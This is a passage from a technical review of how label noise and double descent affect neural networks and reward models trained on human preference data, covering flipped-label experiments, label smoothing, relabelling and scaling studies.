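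They also tried keeping a network wide while removing a random subset of its trainable weights before training. Keeping an intermediate share of the weights gave the lowest test loss on photographs of cars with real labelling errors, at noise levels of 30% and 70%. On CIFAR-10, wide but very sparse networks did best, and removing weights reduced the loss further than adjusting the L2 penalty did. A network's width and its number of parameters can therefore have quite different effects on how it handles noise.

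"Use a larger model" is incomplete advice for developers, given these results. Moving from a medium-sized network to a large one can take it past the peak in test error, but it can also take it past the best width, especially if the dataset is small and the penalty stays the same. Developers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing only two sizes.

### Where the wrong labels go

A network that fits every wrong label can still predict well only if those labels affect few of its other predictions. Several recent experiments examined the internals of networks to see how this happens.

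Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, taught two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons on half of the 12,769 possible questions for 200,000 epochs. They found double descent with several activation functions, optimisers and arithmetic operations. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger widths. Past the threshold, wider networks predicted at least as well as narrower ones, although accuracy levelled off with some activation functions.

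For one type of network, this task has a known solution in which each neuron's weights follow a wave of a single frequency. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the matching frequency in its input weights. Networks trained with 80% wrong labels then answered new questions almost perfectly. They had learned the rule, but the parts of the weights that stored wrong labels had masked it.

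An 80% noise rate is less extreme here than it sounds because the wrong labels are spread over 112 answers, so the rule still fits far more labels than any single wrong pattern does. With preference pairs, flipping 80% of the labels would teach a model the opposite preference. The filter also requires knowing the form of the solution in advance. When Liu and Lu instead tried removing whole neurons with a method that didn't require this knowledge, accuracy improved much less. The rule and the memorised labels seem to share the same neurons.

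Label noise damages some networks mainly near the output. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. To compare two networks, they found each test image's nearest neighbour in one network's hidden layer and checked how close that neighbour was in the other's. The average result is near 0 if images that are close in one layer are also close in the other, and near 1 if the two sets of distances are unrelated.

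For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, this measure followed a double descent curve much like that of the test error. Near the threshold, two networks trained on the same labels organised the images in noticeably different ways, so the variance account also applies to the hidden layers. In very wide networks, hidden layers trained with moderate label noise became almost equivalent to those trained on correct labels. The last layer's outputs, however, still differed between networks and depended on the noise level.

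If the noise in a reward model were also concentrated in its final linear layer, retraining that layer on a small set of carefully checked pairs might remove much of the damage. But we can't safely infer this from small image classifiers, and Umar and colleagues list language tasks as future work.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest had seven layers and trained for 100,000 epochs, while the networks with five and three layers trained for a million. For about the first 100 epochs, the largest network fitted only the correctly labelled images. Its test loss then rose as the network learned the wrong labels, and began to fall again after about 7,000 epochs. Neither smaller network showed this second descent.

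All three networks eventually fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, so fitting all the labels was not enough to make test loss fall again. In the five- and seven-layer networks, the later layers increasingly separated correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones of the same class. The three-layer network separated them much less, and its test loss rose without recovering. Separation seems necessary for a second descent but not sufficient, since the five-layer network had no second descent either. The experiment cannot show whether depth or width mattered, because it used only one network of each size and changed both together.

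Liu and Lu's networks learned in the opposite order, fitting wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start. Liu and Lu saw this with several optimisers and with a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They suggest that it happens when every update uses the whole training set, because a wrong label can then influence the update more than a correct one. Kubo and colleagues instead updated their networks after every 512 images. Early stopping protects a model from noise only if the model learns the correct labels first, so this protection may depend on training details that developers choose for other reasons.

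### Does the peak come from counting parameters?

Some researchers argue that double descent looks strange only because people use the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counts a poor proxy. He prefers effective dimensionality, which estimates how many directions in parameter space the data pin down:

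effective dimensionality = sum of h/(h + α)

Each h is the curvature of the loss along one direction, and α is a positive constant. A direction with high curvature adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one with low curvature adds nearly 0. In ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100, the sum rose with width until the networks could fit their training data. It then fell along with the test loss, so by this measure the networks became simpler as they widened past that point.

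In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) use a different measure, the number of effective parameters. They approximate each prediction of a trained network as a weighted sum of the training labels. They then average the sum of the squared weights over a set of inputs and multiply it by the number of training examples, n. This gives one effective parameter for a model that always predicts the average label, and n for a model that copies the label of a single training example.

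The researchers calculated this number separately for training and test inputs, in networks of increasing width that learned to tell cats from dogs. They found that double descent goes together with a gap between the two numbers. Ridgeless regression shows why. In the simplest linear case, with g features per training example, the numbers are:

| g | Effective parameters on training inputs | Effective parameters on test inputs |
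|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5n | n |
| 0.9 | 0.9n | 9n |
| 1.1 | n | 10n |
| 2 | n | n |
| 10 | n | 0.11n |

Complexity on the training inputs rises to n and stays there, because the model reproduces each label exactly. Complexity on test inputs peaks at the threshold and then falls. Multiplying the last column by the noise variance and dividing by n gives the error from label noise in the earlier least-squares formula.

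This supports the claim that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, but the peak is still a problem. The effective number of parameters, which is a better measure, also peaks because it tracks how strongly noise affects new predictions. Developers choose a model's size before training and cannot directly choose its effective number of parameters. If the size they choose is near the threshold, the error is high regardless of which measure is plotted on the horizontal axis.

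Nakkiran and colleagues had already stopped relying on parameter counts. They also rejected Rademacher complexity and VC dimension, two classical measures of how flexible a class of models is. Neither measure depends on how many labels are wrong or how long training lasts, but changing either of these factors moves the peak in test error.

### Does it matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent rarely appears in real applications, because developers normally use early stopping and other regularisation, which should remove it. They add that large studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size have generally not found a peak. They still think double descent is worth studying, because it has led researchers to correct broader ideas about memorisation and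 the bias-variance trade-off.

The experiments largely support Jeffares and van der Schaar on early stopping. Most peaks vanish when every network stops at its best epoch, and the one known exception used labels without added noise. The main weakness of their argument is the word "appropriate", which they put before "regularisation". An L2 penalty of 0.0005 is common in image classification, but Xue and colleagues still saw double descent with it at 20% noise, and doubling it led to the final rise. Regularisation therefore has to suit the noise level, the amount of data and the size of the network.

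The missing peak in studies of language models is weaker evidence against double descent than it seems. Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparametrised, meaning they do not have more parameters than training examples. Models that are far from fitting all their data are below the threshold, where the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues also predicts that larger models do better. The situation is different when developers turn a language model into a reward model, because they train a large model on a small set of labels.

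Training for a single epoch gives a stronger reason to doubt that an interpolation peak will appear. The model trains on each example only once, so each update should, on average, also reduce the loss on new examples from the same source. If training ends before the model has fitted the wrong labels, it never reaches the interpolation threshold, and there should be no peak.

The experiments on deep networks do not test this argument, because their training runs were so long. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNet18s for 4,000 epochs, Liu and Lu used 200,000, and Kubo and colleagues used up to a million. The argument would also be weaker for data in which the same prompts and responses appear in many pairs, since a single epoch would then repeat the same text. In Liu and Lu's experiments, wider networks memorised labels in fewer epochs, so a training schedule short enough to prevent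 memorisation in one model may be too long for a larger one.

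## Experiments on reward models with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers measure how wrong labels affect a reward model by flipping a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, training on the result and testing on held-out pairs with unflipped labels. Accuracy usually falls only a little until they flip about 30% of the labels. This small drop is weaker evidence against an interpolation peak than it seems, because a peak requires models that come close to fitting the flipped labels, and most of the models in these experiments probably did not.

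### What the flips add

The labels that researchers leave alone are not all correct. If a share e of the original labels is wrong and they flip a share p at random, the new share of wrong labels is

e + p − 2ep

The "noise-free" baseline in these experiments already contains wrong labels. With this initial error rate e at 25%, flipping 30% of the labels at random raises the share of wrong ones to 40% rather than 55%, because some flips correct wrong labels.

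Flipping labels deliberately has an advantage over natural noise because researchers know which labels they changed. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly. If it has learned only general patterns, it matches about 30% of the flipped training labels, and with a quarter of the labels flipped, its training accuracy is about 60%. If it interpolates, it matches every training label, including the flipped ones, so its training accuracy is 100%. Accuracy on the flipped pairs, or at least the final training loss, would therefore show whether a model had interpolated, which test accuracy alone cannot show.

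### Accuracy by model and dataset

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models from four starting models on four public datasets. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy on held-out pairs each model kept after they flipped 30% of the training labels.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
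| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Overall, accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. The chat and safety scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, also changed little until 40%.

These percentages overstate how well the models hold up, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, guessing alone keeps 71% of that peak. With the same peak, keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, which preserves about four fifths of the advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9%, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, would mean an accuracy of 55%, which preserves only about a quarter.

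The 1-billion-parameter model kept more of its accuracy than the smaller OPT model on every dataset, and more than the larger base Llama 2 model. A peak near 7 billion parameters could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary overfitting or differences in pretraining, since the models come from three families. The chat version of Llama 2 is the same size as the base version but did far better on HH-RLHF, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset. Shen and colleagues do not report the number of epochs, any penalty or the final training loss, so the table is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

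They also varied the amount of data without flipping any labels. Larger training sets gave small gains on held-out pairs from the same dataset but sometimes lowered RewardBench scores. A drop caused by double descent should also appear on the held-out pairs, so the lower benchmark scores more likely reflect a mismatch between the training data and the benchmark.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0% and 50% of the HH-RLHF labels for two networks, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels flipped and reached chance only at 50%.

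The accuracy figures understate how much the rankings changed. With 10% of the labels flipped, the preferred response changed in 11% of pairs, though two training runs on identical labels would also disagree on some pairs. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, yet the correlation between scores and response length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 without flips. A reward model seems to rely more on simple features such as length as the labels become less informative.

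### Why confidence falls before accuracy does

Suppose annotators would record A as preferred with probability q. After researchers flip a share p of the labels, the best possible prediction is

p + (1 − 2p)q

When 30% of labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. The corresponding score gaps shrink from 2.20 to 0.66 and from 0.41 to 0.16. Both preferences stay above 50%, so the correct ranking does not change. Random flips reverse the ranking only when more than half of the labels are flipped. Accuracy still falls somewhat because smaller gaps are harder to estimate from limited data.

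Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in all models and datasets, though to different extents. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. They also measured expected calibration error, which is the average difference between the predicted and actual share of preferences across groups of predictions with similar probabilities. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, this error fell from 0.183 with no labels flipped to 0.086 with 30% flipped.

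This does not mean that wrong labels improve a reward model's probabilities in general. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to preferences it gets right 80% of the time, an error of 15 percentage points. Training on flipped labels might lower its confidence to 68% and its accuracy to 78%. The error would then be only 10 points, but the model would be underconfident. The same drop in confidence would have made a well-calibrated model worse. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that always answers 50%, because each pair enters the calculation in both orders.

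The movement towards 50% is also indirect evidence that Shen and colleagues' models did not interpolate their training data. In the linear theory, a model that separates its training labels becomes extremely confident about new pairs as training continues. These models became less confident as noise increased, so they probably had not fitted most of the flipped labels.

Wu's score gaps are harder to interpret. If a model predicted the best probabilities, its gaps would halve by the time researchers had flipped 25% of the labels, and sooner for clear preferences. DeBERTa's average gap halved at 16%, as expected, but Gemma's halved only at 33%. Gemma may have fitted some flipped labels, which would widen its gaps. The optimiser may also have widened them, since common optimisers such as Adam scale up weak gradients.

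### Training length and the flipped labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on 8,677 pairs from HelpSteer2, where annotators grade each comparison from −3 to +3. Their method learns thresholds that map the gap between two responses' scores to one of the seven grades. They put an L2 penalty on the thresholds, found no benefit from weight decay on the network, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

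The experiments used two kinds of noise. The first moved a grade up or down by one step, and the second replaced it with a random grade. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy.

| Share of labels changed | Shifted by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the stability under shifts to the learned thresholds. Another, simpler explanation is that a shift of one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. That column is therefore weak evidence about flipped labels.

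A random grade reverses a preference three times in seven. Replacing half the labels with random grades therefore flipped about 21% of them, and accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. Replacing three quarters flipped about 32%, and accuracy fell by about 12 points. These results come from one fixed random seed, so differences of a few points may be chance.

Accuracy on the training labels fell as noise increased, and it barely improved when every label was random. The network had almost a million parameters per training pair but still could not fit 8,677 random labels in five epochs. By Nakkiran and colleagues' definition, the effective model complexity of this training procedure on random labels was below 8,677, so models trained on the noisiest labels were below the interpolation threshold. The model had started to memorise some labels even without added noise, since it predicted the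 exact grade for 60% of the training pairs but only 30% of the test pairs.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in a set of 40,000 preference pairs. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters for two epochs using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Their own reward model builds each score from a few non-negative factors and treats the factors as uncertain. A small penalty keeps their distribution close to a starting assumption. These are the accuracies on held-out pairs for the older of two Gemma versions:

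| Reward model | No flips | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairwise logistic loss | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| With label smoothing | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| Bayesian model | 74.2% | 71.8% |

The Bayesian model led the ordinary one by 5.4 points without flipped labels and 5.8 points with them, so almost none of the lead came from resistance to noise at this level. The Bayesian model's learning rate was also five times higher, which could explain part of the lead. With 40% of the labels flipped, the improvement was larger, up to 16.7%.

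Two epochs of LoRA training probably left the ordinary model far from interpolation. Averaging three such models, trained on the original labels with an L2 penalty, raised accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%. Near an interpolation peak, most of the error comes from variance, so averaging should help much more there. This evidence is weak, though, because the three models started from the same pretrained weights and may have made similar mistakes.

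### The missing comparison of sizes

No published experiment seems to have trained reward models of different sizes to near-zero loss on data with the same share of flipped labels. Wu compared only two sizes, which is too few to show a peak between them, and the models had different architectures. Shen and colleagues compared more sizes but mixed model families.

The experiment looks feasible. Verhoeven and colleagues built their reward models from a 1-billion-parameter language model and report that the reward models had memorised most of their preference pairs by the end of training, so longer runs might be enough to fit the rest. A good version would train models of many sizes from one family on the same flipped labels and report accuracy on the flipped pairs separately.

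Training should also continue after the training loss reaches zero. In the arithmetic experiments of Liu and Lu, networks quickly reached 100% accuracy on noisy training labels, but their accuracy on new questions improved substantially only much later. If training stopped too soon, a temporary rise in error could look permanent.

### Label smoothing and relabelling

Label smoothing trains a reward model to give the recorded preference a probability of 1 − α instead of 1. With α = 0.1, the loss on a pair reaches its minimum of 0.33 at a score gap of 2.2 and rises beyond it, so training discourages very large gaps.

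Label smoothing limits a reward model's confidence, but the model can still interpolate the labels, including the wrong ones, by giving every recorded preference a gap of 2.2. In a model that has not memorised its labels, smoothing mostly shrinks all the gaps, much as random flips do, and leaves the ranking unchanged. This may be why smoothing did not improve held-out accuracy for Duan and colleagues. It did raise the RewardBench score from 61.1% to 65.8% with 25% of the labels flipped, but it made little difference to that score with ten times as much data.

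For a linear model trained to convergence, smoothing could bring back the sharp peak of least squares. The smoothed loss reaches its minimum only when all n score gaps equal exact target values. This gives n equations of the same kind as in least squares, so the threshold for a perfect fit moves to p = n. This is an inference from the linear theory, not an experimental result.

Relabelling is meant to correct wrong labels. Wang and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF training pairs by the average score gap from their ten reward models and trained a new model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and models trained on the next two were close to 50% accuracy. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, models trained on those tenths did better.

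Correcting labels does not prevent interpolation. When Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of the lowest tenth of the full dataset, most of the predicted probabilities reached 0 or 1 after about 5,000 training steps instead of 10,000. The model could fit its labels sooner because fewer of them contradicted the general pattern. In double descent terms, relabelling lowers the interpolation threshold as well as the label noise.

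Another of their experiments used only the tenth of the data with the largest gaps. Without soft labels, the training loss fell rapidly to zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and improved performance considerably. These pairs probably contained few wrong labels, so soft labels helped by limiting overconfidence and the learning of superficial patterns.

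*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, combines these ideas. The new target for each pair is the sigmoid of the ten models' average score gap. In one example, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the label prefers "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice. The average gap is −5.86, so the target probability for the recorded preference is 0.3%, which amounts to reversing the label. The pair about a running routine has a gap of 0.0027 and gets a target of 50.1%. A pair whose preferred response refuses to reveal a singer's home address has a gap of 9.16 and a target of 99.99%.

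Unlike uniform smoothing, this method can stop a model from fitting particular wrong labels, because a target below 50% pushes the model away from the recorded preference. Iterative data smoothing also weakens individual labels, but gradually, during training.

The method works only if the ten models have not memorised the data. An interpolating model gives every recorded preference a positive gap, so it would not identify any label as wrong. Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch. In their curves, accuracy on training and validation pairs rose together during the first epoch, but afterwards only training accuracy improved. Training must therefore stop early for the models that detect noise, even if it continues for the final reward model.

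Annotators' grades of how strongly they prefer a response can also provide soft labels, for example a target of 95% for a strong preference and 65% for a weak one. Afsharrad and colleagues compared soft labels with a loss that requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences. Soft labels had the higher average RewardBench score in only two of six comparisons, so they are not a reliable remedy on their own.

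### Random flips and human noise

Random flips affect clear and close comparisons equally, while people mostly disagree about close ones. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are clear and the other half are so close that people label them at random. About 25% of the labels are then wrong, but every label on a clear pair is correct, so a model can safely learn large reward differences for those pairs. If researchers instead flip 25% of the labels in a dataset of clear pairs, the best prediction for every pair falls to 75% confidence in the better response. The fall in confidence that Shen and colleagues measured may therefore vary much more between pairs when the noise comes from people.

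Wu tested whether it matters which pairs have wrong labels. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both networks, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. For DeBERTa, the preferred response changed in 40% of pairs after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips. Wu attributes the difference to close pairs providing most of the learning signal.

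This result is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In a linear model with normally distributed features, flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs would leave 86% of the signal in the first training step, while flipping the clearest 30% would reverse the signal's direction. Wang and colleagues also found that flipping the pairs with the lowest score gaps helped. The two studies may have measured the margin differently. Until someone repeats Wu's experiment, it is safer not to assume that wrong labels on close pairs are either harmless or especially damaging.

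Noise in human labels can also follow patterns, unlike random flips. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on the original validation labels and on labels from GPT-4. Models trained without noise correction did better on the original labels, but their accuracy fluctuated much more on the GPT-4 labels. Fitting random mistakes in the training data cannot help a model predict random mistakes in other data. The noise must therefore contain patterns that the training and validation labels share, unless the correction removed genuine human preferences that GPT-4 lacks.

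Asking annotators to justify their choices may not catch these errors. Wu had 50 people compare responses and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

Early stopping may also work less well against human label noise than against simulated noise. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated label errors in named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Models memorised real errors from crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models almost immediately, but simulated errors only later. In a test with crowd labels, a network without pretraining also began to overfit to the errors, so pretraining was not the only cause of memorisation. If preference labels behave the same way, a reward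 model could learn annotators' shared mistakes within its first epoch, before early stopping can help.

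## Studies of reward models fitted to human judgements

Several developers have trained reward models of many sizes on the same human labels, mostly to find out whether a larger model or more data was worth the cost. Accuracy usually rose smoothly with model size and the amount of data, with no obvious interpolation peak. But most of these models were trained for a single epoch, which is probably too short to fit many wrong labels, so the smooth curves are weak evidence about what happens at the interpolation threshold.

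### Accuracy rises with size and data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labellers chose the better of two short summaries in about 64,000 comparisons. The researchers trained seven models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about 1.8 percentage points each time the model size doubled and by about 1.1 points each time the data doubled. At those rates, the largest model would be about 11 points more accurate than the smallest, while the largest dataset would add about 3 points over the smallest.

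Two further tests had clearer answers. In the first, labellers made small edits to improve a summary. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the edited version 79.4% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a model with 6.7 billion and 84.1% for a separate group of people. In the second, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary. The smaller model preferred the original in 92.9% of cases and the larger one in 97.2%, so the larger model erred less than half as often.

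*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covered a wider range of sizes, with seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. The data were about 140,000 comparisons from chats in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The researchers left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference, which probably removed many pairs that were hard to judge.

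Accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with model size and the amount of data, so multiplying either by a fixed factor added about the same number of points each time. The trend was steadier when Bai and colleagues trained on only helpfulness or only harmlessness comparisons. They saw more complex patterns, which no simple curve described, on some other data, including the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. A peak or ordinary variation between training runs could cause such irregularities, and seven widely spaced model sizes are too few to distinguish the two.

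### When more training raises the test loss

Human comparisons are expensive, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They made 15 million pairs, each with two answers to the same question. The preferred answer was the one with more upvotes after subtracting downvotes, with the questioner's acceptance counting as an extra upvote. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one epoch.

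Accuracy on held-out votes improved with both size and data. On tests from other sources, the effect of more training data depended on the kind of test:

| Test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with planted flaws | loss falls | loss falls | loss falls |
| Questions with verifiable answers | no improvement | mixed | loss falls |
| Opinions of people or GPT-4 | flat or rising | flat or rising | flat or rising |

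Repeated exposure to the same labels cannot explain the apparent overfitting in the last row, because no training pair was repeated. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models and the test judges weighted style differently. As the models grew and were trained on more data, their scores depended less on answer length, whereas many of the judges liked long answers. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human opinion tests, though not on GPT-4's labels. The correction did not make the loss fall with more training data, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

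Wrong test labels may be part of the answer. One test question asks whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It does not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The labeller preferred a false proof to the response with this counterexample. The reward model scored the correct response 2.60 higher, which gives a loss of 2.67 on the recorded label. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69, and a gap twice as large would have given a loss of 5.21.

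A better reward model can therefore have a higher test loss. Suppose a quarter of the test labels are wrong, and one model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, with 70% confidence in each choice. Its test loss is 0.696. A second model, which ranks 90% correctly with 90% confidence, has a test loss of 0.765. The second model is more accurate and equally well calibrated against the correct labels, yet its test loss is higher than that of a model that gives every response the same score. A rise in test loss is poor evidence of an interpolation peak unless someone has checked the test labels.

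### How noisy test labels hide a peak

As long as fewer than half of the test labels are wrong, random errors in them do not reverse the order of two models' expected accuracies in this way, but they do shrink the difference. Rewritten for accuracy, the earlier formula for measured error becomes

measured accuracy = q + a(1 − 2q)

where a is the true accuracy and q is the share of wrong test labels. The next table applies it to three imaginary reward models, the middle one of which sits at an interpolation peak.

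| Model | True accuracy | Measured at q = 0.10 | Measured at q = 0.25 | Measured at q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 74% | 65% | 56% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 58% | 55% | 52% |
| Large | 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |

True accuracy drops by 20 points from the small model to the intermediate one, but measured accuracy drops by only 10 points at q = 0.25 and 4 points at q = 0.40. Chance variation also grows as measured accuracy moves towards 50%. For models with a true accuracy near 90%, detecting the same difference takes about nine times as many test pairs at q = 0.25 as with clean labels.

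Noisy test labels could hide a modest peak in the results of Bai and colleagues, but probably not a large one. Their standard split held out 5% of the data, or about 7,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of roughly half a point. Even with a quarter of the labels wrong, a true 10-point drop in accuracy would appear as a 5-point drop, well above the standard error.

Agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of q. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed 72% of the time. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, q is about 17%. A perfect reward model would have a measured accuracy of 83%, and the measured gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size would correspond to a true gain of about 2.7 points.

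Another of their measurements supports this noise model. Labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority label of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers made errors independently and at the same rate, the second figure would be 78%. If the disagreement came entirely from pairs that were coin tosses, a majority vote would not have increased agreement. Wrong labels in this dataset therefore seem to behave largely like individual mistakes, although the researchers could measure this only on the subset of pairs with enough labels.

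Under the same assumption, collecting three labels for each test pair would reduce q from 17% to about 8%. Measured differences between models would then be 85% of their true size instead of 66%. This is much cheaper than relabelling the training data, because test sets are small. To choose between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues instead kept only validation labels that labellers had given with high confidence, using a cut-off above which the researchers expected 80% agreement with their own judgement.

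The formula also shows why it can be misleading to treat agreement between people as the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. On summaries of news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time and labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model was about as good as one labeller. But a perfect judge would have agreed with those labels about 79% of the time, so larger models could still have improved substantially, or done worse at some sizes.

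### Why smooth curves do not rule out a peak

Every model in these studies had far more parameters than preference pairs:

| Study | Preference pairs | Parameters per pair | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000 | 2,500 to 1.6 million | 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | about 140,000 | 90 to 370,000 | usually 1 |
| Wang and colleagues (*WorldPM*) | 15 million | 100 to 4,800 | 1 |

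All of these models would be well past the interpolation threshold by parameter count, but most are probably still below it after one epoch by effective model complexity. Larger models should tend to do better on either side of the threshold, so only a group that includes models on both sides of it could show a peak in test error.

The models' calibration suggests that they were below the interpolation threshold. Bai and colleagues compared the difference between two responses' scores with how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. The predicted probabilities were very accurate for models trained only on helpfulness data, and slightly underconfident for models trained on the mixture. A model that had fitted all its noisy labels would probably be far too confident.

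Attempts to remove noisy labels give weaker evidence. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but that including them still improved accuracy. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. Near an interpolation peak, wrong labels cause most of the error, so removing the noisiest ones should have made a clear difference. However, filtering also leaves less data, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

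Wang and colleagues filtered their forum data by removing pairs in which an existing reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes. This hardly changed results for StackExchange, but it raised the RewardBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Quora data from 69.0% to 85.4%. The filter may have removed noise, but it also left only labels that agreed with an already good reward model, so some of the gain could come from learning to reproduce that model's preferences.

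The researchers also trained models only on the StackExchange pairs that the filter would have removed. These models scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the apparent contradictions in forum votes reflect real human preferences and that developers should not treat them as noise. But the filter removes pairs whose labels contradict the existing reward model's choice, so a model trained on them would learn the opposite preferences even if all those votes were mistakes.

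Choosing models by validation performance can also hide a peak. For their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They then kept the model that did best on validation data. Since results should vary most between runs near the threshold, picking the best of ten runs would flatten a peak. This is sensible for a developer who needs one good reward model, but an experiment on double descent should report the average over seeds.

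Larger language models are also more capable before they are fitted to human judgements, and this advantage can cancel the harm from a peak. At 1.8 points per doubling, a model four times as large should gain 3.6 points. If it also lost 3.6 points because it was near the threshold, the curve would look flat between those two sizes.

How the starting model was trained can matter more than its size. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained about 120 reward models and tested them on a new benchmark, where the model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Reward models built on 70-billion-parameter language models scored 2.7 to 4.0 points higher than 8-billion-parameter ones from the same family trained on the same preference data. But at 8 billion parameters, replacing the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's instruction-tuned version raised the score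 from 64.9 to 72.8, slightly above the 72.2 of a reward model built on a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. A comparison of sizes therefore needs starting models that went through the same stages of training.

### One epoch or several

Reward models are usually trained for one epoch. Malik and colleagues list several examples, including the one for InstructGPT, the instruction-following language model OpenAI described in 2022. They also note that several recent reward models were trained for two or more epochs, without a published comparison to justify the choice.

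They made that comparison themselves, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and training on 270,000 preference pairs. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest one. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so multiplying it by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of how much training a model received. On a scale where the least-trained model received 1 unit, scores rose from 57.2 at 1 unit to about 60 at 2 and 3 units and 63.5 at 6 units, then fell to 61.9 at 9 units, 55.6 at 20 and 49.8 at 60. The two settings with 3 units, one with three epochs and the other with one, both scored 60.0.

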